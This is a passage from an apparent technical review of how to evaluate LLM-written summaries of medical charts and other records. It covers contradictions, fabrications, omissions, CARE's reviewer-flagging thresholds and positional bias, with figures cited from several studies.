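The pharmacist needs the kidney result because some drugs require a lower dose when the kidneys work poorly. The pharmacist also needs the type of reaction because it helps show which other antibiotics are safe. The surgeon cares more about bleeding and the risks of an anaesthetic.

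A different summary can reverse the order, covering 83% of the pharmacist's list and 33% of the surgeon's: "Allergic to penicillin (facial swelling). Warfarin stopped on 3 March. Kidney function down since January. Do not give ibuprofen." Which summary is more complete therefore depends on who is reading it.

The objection is right about that, but coverage still isn't arbitrary, because once the pharmacist has fixed the list, anyone can check that the first summary lacks three of the items on it. Half of the facts are also the same for both readers, including the penicillin allergy, which is the most dangerous one to omit for either. A hospital could require these shared facts in every summary and add a few items for each kind of reader, as long as it sets the lists before anyone sees the summaries.

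Some disagreement about importance also comes from vague instructions rather than different readers. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of 171 details without a rubric, the models' agreement beyond chance was 0.18. With the written rubric, two models reached 0.66 on 683 details. The models and details differed, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement, but it does specify a reader, since its test is whether "the next clinician reading the note" would plausibly act differently. Even so, when a physician author regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the critical-fact rule, the physician at first called only one critical, though all ten seemed clinically material.

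## Finding contradictions with the record and within the summary

"Continue warfarin" is easier to prove wrong than the invented heart scan, because line 3 of the chart contradicts it. A checker can show "Warfarin stopped" beside the claim, and a doctor can decide in seconds whether the claim is wrong. For the heart scan, the checker can only report that it found no scan in the chart.

Evaluations often don't preserve this difference. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes prompts that ask for every fact in a summary that can't be verified from the text, and the prompts call all of these facts inconsistencies. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) has separate checks for numbers, timelines and clinical states that can't occur together, but a claim that fails any of them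 gets the same label, "Not Supported". VeriFact's "Not Supported" label doesn't preserve the difference either.

A judge prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* separates contradictions from unsupported claims. It labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed", and a claim that the reference never mentions must be labeled "not addressed" even if it is plausible. However, the reference is a summary by the patient's own clinician rather than the chart. The prompt also counts any change in certainty as a contradiction, whether the claim becomes more or less certain. Its contradiction counts will therefore be higher than counts that separate out tentative diagnoses restated as definite.

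### Whether to use the label at all

Ramnath and colleagues replace "contradiction", which they say overlaps with other labels, with ten narrower types of error. LLM judges looked for eight of these in the 192 summaries. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

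| Type of error | Under the definitions used here | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | Contradiction | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | Contradiction | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Details linked to the wrong things | Contradiction | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Changed meaning | Mostly contradiction | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Invented conversation | Fabrication | 62.8% | 64.7% |
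| Added explanation | Fabrication | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Speaker's claim stated as fact | Fabrication | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Skipped turn | Omission | 82.9% | 60.3% |

The other two types are assumptions about a speaker's identity, which no summary made, and missing details of any kind, which the judges did not look for.

The narrow types are clearly useful, because a single score for contradictions would have hidden a weakness in both judges. They detected swapped turns fairly well but did hardly better than guessing on changed meaning, which would include writing "tofu" where a speaker said "mushroom". Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges let more changes of meaning pass than the annotators did.

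A reviewer has to check a flagged contradiction differently from a flagged fabrication, and a narrow error type such as "wrong name" doesn't show which check applies. For a contradiction, the reviewer can demand the refuting passage and reject the flag if there isn't one. A fabrication has no such passage, so the reviewer has to decide whether the search was thorough enough. An evaluation can keep both kinds of information by recording "contradiction" first and the cause, such as a wrong name, second.

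The experiments don't show that the broad label hurts detection either. When Ramnath and colleagues asked judges only whether a sentence contradicted the dialogue or added something new, GPT-5 scored 66.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.4%. With the narrow types in the prompt, they scored 67.2% and 68.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 64.4% to 61.0%.

### CuraView: six errors with refuting evidence and one without

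Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, build their whole classification on whether refuting evidence exists. Six of their seven error types conflict with something in the patient's record. The seventh, the invented fact, has neither support nor any evidence against it, such as an appendectomy that nobody recorded. Their detector grades each sentence on a four-step scale:

- E1: the record explicitly supports it.
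- E2: the record supports it indirectly, as long-term metformin supports a claim of diabetes.
- E3: the record has no support for it.
- E4: the record contradicts it, and the detector must cite the conflicting entry.

To train and test the detector, Ye and colleagues took 250 emergency-department patients from a public collection and had an LLM insert errors into the accounts of their hospital stays. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences from the other 50. For each sentence, the system searches a network that links the patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and other entries, so that a claim about a drug can also bring up, for example, the record that it was stopped.

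Before training, the model caught 43.0% of the planted contradictions. After training it caught 90.9%, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. F1, a score that combines those two rates, rose from 0.554 to 0.831. The results by type are much lower:

| Planted error | Training examples | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 1,692 | 0.081 | 0.482 |
| Drug or dose | 939 | 0.381 | 0.594 |
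| Vital sign or other number | 374 | 0.514 | 0.600 |
| Diagnosis | 334 | 0.095 | 0.278 |
| Reversed negation | 305 | 0.109 | 0.154 |
| Date or time | 210 | 0.632 | 0.625 |
| Invented fact | 188 | 0.058 | 0.111 |

No single error type scores near the overall 0.831, so that figure presumably counts as correct the cases where the detector flags the right sentence but names the wrong kind of error. A hospital could use such a detector to find suspicious sentences, but not to count how many wrongly add or drop a "not".

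The planted errors also make the test easier than real use. The generator extracted evidence from the record and then wrote a sentence that conflicted with it, so an entry in the record clearly refuted nearly every contradiction. The generator's log of changes served as the answer key and agreed with a manual check of a sample about 97% of the time. The default target is to rewrite 40% of sentences. Real summaries should contain far fewer contradictions, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

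E3 and E4 can also be hard to tell apart. In one test sentence, the generator changed "No cardiac disease history" to a history of heart attack. The detector correctly flagged this as a contradiction, but it cited "Cardiac history: No records" as evidence. An empty history leaves a heart attack unsupported but doesn't contradict it.

Ye and colleagues then ran the detector on summaries that Meditron-7B, an older medical model, wrote for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as invented facts. If these flags are right, fabrications greatly outnumber contradictions in that model's summaries. But no physician checked the flags, and the detector was worst at identifying invented facts in the main test.

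### Showing the judge the passage that refutes the claim

The usual way to find a contradiction with the record is an *entailment test*, in which a model classifies whether a passage from the record entails a claim from the summary, contradicts it or does neither. A small classifier can do this one passage at a time. An LLM judge costs more but can check the claim against several dated passages together.

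Either way, the judge needs both the 2021 entry and the one recording that warfarin was stopped. A search for the whole claim may miss the second, so it is safer to search for just the subject, "warfarin", and give the judge every matching entry in date order. The judge should also have to quote the words that refute the claim, because a reviewer can check a quotation quickly.

Simple rules can catch some contradictions without a judge. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs* compares values and units in the summary with those in the record, and rejects combinations such as "intubated" and "spontaneously breathing on room air". These rules are easy to inspect but can be too literal. In one consultation from the census by Fox and colleagues, the clinician allowed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day. The note read "500mg up to four times daily". A rule that compared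 only the strength and the frequency would find a match, although the maximum daily dose had fallen from 4,000 mg to 2,000 mg.

### The withdrawn thumb splint

In the same census, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and withdrew the proposal at once ("sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm"), but two scribes still recorded the splint as applied. The length of the retrieved passage matters here because a passage that ends before the withdrawal would leave out the evidence that contradicts the summary.

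Suppose a checker searches the transcript for "thumb spica" and retrieves only the sentence in which the clinician proposes that splint. A lenient judge may accept the note because the clinician suggested the splint. A strict judge will reject it, because a proposal doesn't show that anyone applied the splint, but will probably label it unsupported rather than contradicted. Only a judge who also sees the next sentence can call the note a contradiction and quote the withdrawal. The same note can therefore count as correct, as a fabrication or as a contradiction, depending on where the retrieved passage ends.

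The remedy is to include several turns of conversation after each match and ask whether anyone later corrected or withdrew the statement. This matters for any transcript, since people often change their minds as they talk. Some of the faulty notes also contradicted their own plan sections, so comparing the claims within each note would have exposed the problem, though the checker would still have needed the transcript to learn which device was right.

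### A reversed ruling

A summary of a court decision can make an error equivalent to "continue warfarin" by reporting the wrong outcome. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, includes a case in which the Supreme Court rejected an appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. It held that a mortgage contract was void because one party had lacked the mental capacity to make it. A false summary in the benchmark stated that the Supreme Court had upheld the appeal court. The summary also reduced the test for capacity to a fixed IQ threshold.

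Researchers gave 13 models the decision and the summary and asked whether the summary was accurate. A.X-3.1-Light answered yes. The benchmark classifies this as a failure to detect hallucination, although the decision refutes the summary. A.X-3.1-Light answered yes to every item in the benchmark, so this example is weak evidence of how well it detects contradictions.

The results by error type are more informative. The benchmark has 1,414 yes-or-no items across four tasks, one of which is checking summaries:

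| Error type | GPT-5.4, all tasks (F1) | Average of 13 models, all tasks (F1) | Average of 13 models, summaries (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.933 | 0.715 | 86.3% |
| Prompt sensitivity (the answer changes with the wording) | 0.923 | 0.662 | 81.1% |
| Nondeterminism (the answer changes on repetition) | 0.920 | 0.663 | 78.2% |
| Adjudicative overreach (taking over the judge's role) | 0.877 | 0.671 | 77.4% |
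| Demographic bias | 0.845 | 0.696 | – |
| Overcompliance (giving in to a leading question) | 0.830 | 0.645 | – |
| Statutory misapplication | 0.822 | 0.592 | 59.4% |
| Omission | 0.533 | 0.450 | 60.0% |

No row covers contradiction, but the nondeterminism row comes close because its false statements directly contradict an established fact or legal conclusion in the decision. A model had to answer correctly five consecutive times to count as accurate. On summaries, the models did this 78.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for always giving the more common answer. For omissions, they scored 60.0%, compared with 58.2% for the same baseline. Most of these models are small and GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest, but they evidently detect a contradicted ruling much more easily than a missing reason.

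### Comparing the summary with itself

Few summarization studies measure internal contradiction, beyond the PDQI-9's single score for internal consistency. The scribe census is an exception, because one of its twelve searches was for notes that contradict themselves. That search produced 341 candidates that seemed important enough to review, and the strict panel accepted 26 (7.6%). Those 26 make up about 4% of all verified findings. The true share may be higher, because another search could report the same contradiction as a wrong dose or a reversed denial.

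The obvious way to find contradictions within a summary is to split it into claims and compare every pair. A 40-claim summary, about the average length for GPT-5.1 in the Cisco study, has 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of them, a summary with no contradictions will get about eight false alarms. Grouping the claims by subject and comparing only within groups reduces the work. Eight groups of five claims have only 80 such pairs. However, the judge will miss any conflict between claims in different groups, which could happen if "warfarin" and "her blood thinner" are grouped separately.

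Most methods for finding contradictions come from work on other kinds of text. *Lost in Stories* (2026) checks long AI-written fiction. Its judge, o4-mini, first extracts passages likely to conflict, in categories such as timeline and characters, then compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it records both quotations and their positions in the text. This would suit summaries well, because a clinician could see the conflicting sentences side by side.

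*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) uses a version that takes less compute to check answers from mental-health chatbots. One prompt extracts between 5 and 15 factual statements from an answer, and a second searches the whole list for contradictions. The limit of 15 makes sense for a short answer, but in a 40-claim summary it would cover only 105 of the 780 pairs of claims. The check could then find a contradiction only if the first prompt had extracted both of the conflicting claims.

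Comparing claims in pairs also misses contradictions that involve three claims. "Admitted on 3 March", "stayed two nights" and "discharged on 9 March" can't all be true, but any two of them can. People find such cases difficult too. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) planted conflicts in sets of documents, including "conditional" ones, where two documents conflict only in light of a third. Human annotators recognized 17 of 40 conditional conflicts. Some of the planted conflicts may have been unconvincing, but it still seems wise to read the whole summary once after comparing pairs.

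The choice of judge could matter a great deal. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places and asked them either to infer a relation or to report the inconsistency. GPT-4o reported it 15% of the time and o4-mini 99%. Reasoning models generally did better, though DeepSeek-R1 reported it only 58% of the time. Fictional geography is very different from a patient chart, and these models are old, so a hospital should test its own judge by planting a few contradictions in real summaries and counting how many it finds.

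The prompt must also allow the judge to report no contradictions. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) has two versions of a prompt that filters suspicious sentences, one of which requires at least one sentence in the answer. That works for a document with a known contradiction, but it would cause a false alarm on every sound summary.

### Conflicts already in the record

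A summary can agree with an entry in the chart and still mislead, if another entry disagrees. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, looked for such disagreements in 105 real hospital notes. Annotators compared 8,042 items in the notes, such as drugs, measurements and findings, with the hospital's structured tables:

| Type of note | Items | Inconsistent with the tables |
|---|---|---|
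| Discharge summaries | 3,497 | 1,456 (42%) |
| Physician notes | 2,841 | 453 (16%) |
| Nursing notes | 1,704 | 286 (17%) |
| All | 8,042 | 2,195 (27%) |

These figures overstate the number of true conflicts because an item counted as inconsistent whenever the tables did not support it. A drug missing from the tables got the same label as a drug listed there with a different dose. Still, a summarizer that reads both the notes and the tables will often encounter information that doesn't match.

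Kwon and colleagues also built a program to find the mismatches. It splits a note into topics, converts expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates, extracts the items, discards past history and future plans, and looks up the rest in the tables. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and lenient scoring, it correctly classified 73% to 80% of the annotated items, depending on the type of note. An earlier program using the same model correctly classified 28% to 49%. Its most common mistake was to stop searching too soon.

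Those percentages cover consistent and inconsistent items together. Since 73% of all items were consistent, finding every item and labeling it consistent would get about 73% of the labels right without detecting any conflicts. The results therefore show progress in matching notes to tables, but they do not measure how many real conflicts the program would catch.

Finding the conflict is only half the job, because the checker also has to see what the summary did with it. Take the worked chart with the extra line "5 March, pharmacy list: warfarin 5 mg daily". A summary can handle the disagreement in several ways:

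| Summary | What it does with the conflict |
|---|---|
| "Warfarin stopped 3 March; pharmacy list of 5 March still shows it." | Reports it |
| "Warfarin 5 mg daily, per pharmacy list of 5 March." | Takes the later entry and names it |
| "On warfarin." | Takes one side silently |
| "Warfarin stopped." | Takes the other side silently |
| "Warfarin stopped. Takes warfarin 5 mg daily." | Repeats both as facts and contradicts itself |

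Only the first lets the doctor see that somebody needs to phone the pharmacy. The second can at least be traced to the later entry, but that entry may be wrong.

A reader can't tell from "on warfarin" alone whether the model followed the later entry or guessed. Swapping the dates of the two entries and summarizing the chart again, several times for each order, can help distinguish the two. If the model follows the dates, its answer will change with them. If it always writes "on warfarin", it ignores the dates, and if its answers vary while the chart stays the same, it is guessing. The last comparison borrows from methods described in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026), which generate several outputs and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

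The scribe census can't answer this question, because Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient record that could disagree with the conversation. In a clinic where the scribe is connected to the patient's record, a patient may say "I stopped the warfarin" while the medication list still includes it. Before buying a product, a hospital can test for this by planting a few such disagreements in test charts and checking whether the notes mention them.

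## How the length of the record changes the errors and the work of checking

A summary of the six-line chart could include almost everything in it, but a summary of a hospital stay with 25 separate notes has to leave out most of the record. The *compression ratio* is the length of the record divided by the length of the summary. At high ratios, omissions are far more common, but the share of summary sentences with a fabrication changes little.

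*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and Google DeepMind, provides the clearest figures. Llama-3.3-70B, which newer models have overtaken, summarized five collections of medical text. GPT-5 then labeled whether each summary sentence was supported, whether each source sentence was important, and whether the summary covered it. The fabrication column includes contradictions because the labels don't separate the two.

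| Collection | Source text | Source sentences | Compression ratio | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Findings in chest X-ray reports | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| ACI-Bench | Doctor–patient conversations | 52.0 | 1.8 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| MIMIC-BHC | Discharge notes, minus their account of the stay | 115.3 | 6.7 | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Priv-DS | All notes from a hospital stay | 358.5 | 10.0 | 8.5% | 61.0% |
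| SumPubMed | Biomedical research articles | 169.3 | 12.9 | 4.4% | 43.5% |

At these rates, a Priv-DS summary of about 36 sentences contains about three fabrications. The X-ray summaries have about five sentences each and average one fabrication for every three summaries.

### What explains the rise in omissions

The fabrication rate is a share of summary sentences. Bedi and colleagues describe the omission rate only as "per sentence", but their counts imply that it is a share of the *important* source sentences. In 16 of the discharge notes, GPT-5 marked 574 of 1,808 sentences as important and found 279 of those missing from the summary. That is 48.6% of the important sentences and 15.4% of all source sentences. For 15 conversations, the corresponding rates are 14.8% and 3.3%. The omission rate is therefore much higher for the discharge notes than for the conversations with either denominator.

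The labels also depend on a human-written summary of each record, which GPT-5 used as a guide to what was important. If a doctor wrote a detailed account of the stay, anything in it that Llama left out could count as an omission. Two clinicians labeled the same records, and their labels give omission rates of 15% to 16% for the conversations and 45% for the discharge notes, so the rise is not specific to GPT-5's judgment. How much of the rise comes from the human summaries is unknown, because each record had only one.

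Lack of room probably explains much of the omission. The labeled conversations had about 12 important sentences each, and Llama wrote 31 sentences about them. The discharge notes had 36 important sentences, and Llama wrote 14. To cover them all, each summary sentence would have needed to combine 2.5 source sentences, but the average was 1.3. A careful human writer limited to 14 sentences would also have left things out. A hospital could ask for longer summaries, but in the Cisco study longer summaries had fewer omissions and more wrong claims.

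The research articles have the highest compression ratio but fewer omissions than either set of hospital notes, so the ratio can't explain all the differences in omissions. The five collections also differ in length and type of text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of compression.

### Changing the amount of text

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They gave five models 2 to 10 documents of about 750 words each, all news articles or all conversations, and asked for bullet points on one topic. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. With more documents, the summaries covered a smaller share of the relevant points. The share of wrong bullet points changed by about five percentage points for most models, and by up to ten for Gemini.

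This is the same pattern as in the medical collections, and the number of bullets seems to matter here too. Nobody told the models how many points to write, and coverage fell as the number of relevant points outgrew the number of bullets. Belem and colleagues inspected the errors in the news summaries by hand and found that most of the wrong bullets were too general, repetitive or off topic, while outright fabrications made up 0% to 9%.

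In a further test, one kind of fabrication did increase with length. The researchers asked about topics that the documents never discussed, having told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 79%, and models generally did so more often when they had more documents. A hospital template with a heading for heart scans could cause the same problem when the chart contains none, because a longer chart has more material that a model could put under the heading.

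*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) varied the length of summaries of the same texts, then had an LLM answer questions about each text from the summary alone. Below about 300 words, summaries by the small models GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini worked about as well as those by larger models. Above about 500 words, extra length did little to improve the small models' summaries. Some longer summaries led to worse answers, possibly because they contained fabrications or inconsistencies.

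Compression also removes some kinds of facts before others. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers and exceptions to general rules tend to go first. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) measured a similar loss in company filings that GPT-5.4-mini had compressed to a fixed length. Caveats, comparisons and other facts that put a headline result in context fell from 25% of the facts in the filings to 9% of those in the summaries. Most of this context survived in summaries of earnings call transcripts, which were shorter than the filings.

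When an LLM made a different investment decision from the summary than from the source, adding back the missing context restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding back random or routine facts. A required-fact list for a long record should therefore include qualifiers such as the "possible" in "possible pneumonia".

Length affects newer models too. When Liu and colleagues divided their scientific articles into three groups by length, the human-written summaries were rated 0.18 points higher for informativeness than the average of five LLMs in the shortest group and 0.54 points higher in the longest. For faithfulness, the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Because these figures compare models with people, they don't prove that the models fabricated more, but they are a reason not to assume that CARE's fairly flat fabrication rate holds for every summarizer.

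### CARE's two guarantees

CARE is mainly a method for deciding which sentences a reviewer should see. GPT-5-mini scores every sentence five times, and CARE compares the average with thresholds set on records with known errors. Bedi and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep two risks below 15%.

The first risk is that a fabrication in a summary goes unflagged. The judge gives a summary sentence 1 if the record supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial and 0 if there is none. CARE flags every sentence whose average score is at or below a threshold. In the worked summary, "Heart scan normal" would presumably score 0. "Plan: continue warfarin, repeat kidney test in one week" might score 0.5, because half of it is right. The threshold for the discharge notes was 0.60, so CARE would flag both.

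To set the threshold, CARE takes *n* labeled documents and counts those with at least one unflagged fabrication. It chooses the lowest threshold, and so the fewest flags, for which

(documents with an unflagged fabrication + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 labeled documents, up to 51 are allowed to fail, meaning that they contain an unflagged fabrication. The added 1 counts the next document as a possible failure. If that document comes from the same population as the 350, its chance of failing is at most 15%, averaged over possible sets of labeled documents.

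The guarantee for omissions concerns a share. For each record, the loss is

omissions not shown to the reviewer ÷ all omissions

and is zero if there are no omissions. CARE chooses its thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the average loss over all records is at most 15%. A record with 20 omissions, of which the reviewer sees 19, has a loss of 5%.

Bedi and colleagues repeatedly split the documents at random into a set for choosing thresholds and a set for testing. The average share of test summaries with an unflagged fabrication was 5.7% to 12.8%, and the average share of omissions not shown was 2.0% to 10.4%, both below 15%.

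The second guarantee is much weaker for a long record than it sounds. In the three most compressed collections, 56% to 94% of records had at least one omission that the reviewer never saw. All omissions count equally, so the one the reviewer didn't see could be a penicillin allergy. Both guarantees are averages, so neither can be applied to a particular patient.

CARE's guarantees also depend on the labels and on new documents being similar to those used to set the thresholds. Bedi and colleagues tested the thresholds against clinicians' labels on 46 documents, and CARE flagged 73 of the 83 fabricated sentences the clinicians had marked. For the conversations, however, it hid 21.0% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 6.7% by the other's. The fabrication guarantee can also fail on longer records. When a threshold set on the shorter Priv-DS records was applied to longer ones, 17.5%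 of the summaries had an unflagged fabrication, so a hospital should include its longest charts when it sets the thresholds.

### Why the two omission thresholds must be set together

CARE shows the reviewer a source sentence only if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. Together, the two thresholds can hide more omissions than either would alone.

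Suppose a summary of a record has ten omissions, and an importance threshold hides one of them from reviewers. The hospital then adds a coverage threshold so that reviewers don't have to read sentences the summary already includes. If the judge wrongly decides that the summary covers three of the other nine omissions, reviewers miss four of the ten, a loss of 40%, although the hospital measured a loss of 10% when it tested the importance threshold.

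Bedi and colleagues tried this shortcut, and it hid between 18.8% and 49.8% of omissions, exceeding the 15% target in every collection. Using importance alone was safe but showed reviewers more of the source than necessary. For the conversations, it showed them 57.3%, compared with 29.3% when CARE set both thresholds together.

CARE tests pairs of thresholds from a grid of 441. It starts with the pair that shows the whole record and moves towards stricter pairs in an order fixed beforehand. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the labeled documents rule out an average loss above 15%. CARE stops at the first pair that fails and uses the earlier pair that shows the fewest sentences. The fixed order matters because choosing the best-looking of 441 pairs would favor one that did well by luck.

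The test needs at least 19 labeled documents. Even if a pair hides nothing in *n* documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 19. With fewer documents, CARE shows the reviewer everything. With 50 to 100, the amount to read is close to what it is with the full set of labeled documents.

### How much the reviewer still has to read

The table gives the average number of sentences per document that CARE asks a reviewer to check:

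| Collection | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences shown | Omissions among those shown, as a share of all omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 1.2 (24.4%) | 2.1 (26.4%) | 90.4% |
| ACI-Bench | 3.7 (13.7%) | 15.2 (29.3%) | 88.7% |
| MIMIC-BHC | 2.3 (13.5%) | 71.4 (62.0%) | 89.5% |
| Priv-DS | 8.1 (22.6%) | 235.8 (65.7%) | 90.9% |
| SumPubMed | 1.0 (7.7%) | 122.4 (72.2%) | 92.1% |

In a long record, checking for fabrications remains manageable, but checking for omissions does not. To check a Priv-DS summary for omissions, the reviewer has to read 236 source sentences, about two-thirds of the record the summary was meant to replace. About 19% of these sentences repeat something the reviewer has already seen, because doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so merging duplicates would reduce the reading somewhat.

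CARE still does better than chance. A random 62% of the sentences in a discharge note would contain about 62% of the omissions, while CARE's selection contains 89.5%. Most of the reading load comes from the judge's difficulty recognizing omissions, not the strictness of the guarantee. When Bedi and colleagues dropped the guarantee and chose the best-looking pair of thresholds, the load for the three long collections fell by only about 8%. Another setting cut the load for discharge notes to 30 sentences, but these contained only 58.9% of the omissions.

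Changing the summarizer didn't solve the problem either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, reviewers would have to read between 57.6% and 67.9% of the discharge notes, about the same as with Llama. The judge also flagged 37% to 45% of these models' sentences for fabrication, compared with 13.5% of Llama's. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the judge found more of the models' sentences only partly supported, so the extra flags don't show that these models fabricated more.

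Running CARE cost between 0.3 cents for an X-ray report and 87 cents for a Priv-DS record, an expense that matters less than the reading time.

### The 75 clinician reviews

Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of conversations and discharge notes. They could see CARE's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. In each review, the clinician highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

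| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or shown by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions shown by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Almost all of the rise from 50.4% to 79.0% could come from the scoring rule, which counts an omission as covered if CARE showed it, even if the clinician ignored it. Clinicians who worked exactly as before would find 50.4% of the omissions. If CARE's flags independently covered 56.7%, the two together would reach 1 − (0.496 × 0.433) = 78.5%. The clinicians' own highlights rose by 9.9 points, which is encouraging but could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

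There was no sign that CARE improved the final summaries. In the 70 edited versions that GPT-5 relabeled, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without CARE. The clinicians also changed unflagged fabricated sentences about as often as flagged ones.

The reviewers were co-authors of the study and used an earlier version of CARE that showed about 25 source sentences per review. The current version shows 71 for an average discharge note, so the finding that review time did not increase may not apply to it. A better trial would use the current thresholds, include records as long as those in Priv-DS, and have other clinicians count the errors left in the edited summaries.

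### Facts in the middle of a long record

An LLM may also treat a fact differently depending on where it appears in the record. Elaraby and Litman found that models drew mostly on the beginning and end of court opinions. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) asked whether the statements models do take from the middle are also less accurate.

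Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarized scientific papers and sets of news or research articles, each divided into five or ten parts. For sets of 100 documents, the researchers reused summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, compared every summary sentence with every part of the input. The researchers credited each sentence to the part that supported it best, so that a part wouldn't score badly just because the summary said little about it.

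In four of the six collections, most models were more faithful to the first and last parts than to the middle ones. With 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude also did worse in the middle, while Gemini did better there. But the middle of a scientific paper may simply be harder to summarize than its introduction. The researchers therefore reordered the inputs for GPT-4o and put the most important parts first, in the middle or last. These are the faithfulness scores:

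| Collection | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle position scored lowest in only two of the five collections, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that models neglect the middle. The largest effect by far was in the 100-document sets, where putting the important documents last raised the score by 21.9 points. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier research showing that positional bias differs between models and that models tend to favor the end of very long inputs.

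The measurements are also rough. When Wan and colleagues tested MiniCheck against human judgments of long summaries, its balanced accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o reached 64.1% when given the whole input, but reordering the documents changed its accuracy by as much as 7.8 points in one collection. Checking a claim against each document separately and keeping the highest score avoids this sensitivity to order with almost no loss of accuracy. It therefore makes sense to give the judge a long chart one note at a time, except where a claim depends on several notes, as "warfarin continues" does.

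Order may also affect whose views a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect favored whichever group came first. Summaries of meeting transcripts could similarly favor the people who speak early.

### Fabrications near the end of a long summary

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) looked at position in the summary instead of the record. Four models summarized texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Target lengths were 100 to 200 words for the short summaries and up to 30% of the source's length for the long ones. The researchers split each summary into small facts, scored how strongly the source supported each one, and divided the summary into five equal parts.

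The last part usually had the least support. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, from the average of the first four parts to the last, averaged here over the eight lengths of Wikipedia text:

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse in long summaries, but this measure shows that for only two of the four models. (The paper lists the same long-summary scores under Llama in one place and GPT-4o mini in another; the table follows the paper's appendix.) The length of the source made little difference, so the end of a summary can be poorly supported even when the record is fairly short. The scores measure support and don't count errors, so a drop of eight points doesn't mean that eight more facts in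 a hundred were invented.

Belem and colleagues also found later bullet points less accurate, whatever the number of documents, and Ramnath and colleagues found most invented content at the end of dialogue summaries. Three studies with different methods therefore suggest that errors are more common toward the end of a summary. This matters in a clinical note because the plan usually comes last. In the worked summary, for example, "continue warfarin" is in the final sentence.

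Yang and colleagues considered whether summaries naturally end with less reliable material. In human-written news summaries, support from the source dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while in Llama's it fell at the end, so the pattern isn't inherent in summarizing. They suggest that a model writing a long summary relies more and more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source. Llama's attention weights, which measure how much each piece of earlier text influences the next word, fit this explanation. Mistral, which had almost no drop in support in long summaries, did not show the same shift in its weights, but a comparison of two models can't establish a cause.

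Neither position study tested a model newer than 2024. A hospital can check its own summarizer by moving one important fact, such as an allergy, to the beginning, middle and end of a long chart and summarizing each version several times. It can also check whether summaries get less accurate toward the end by counting the errors in each fifth.

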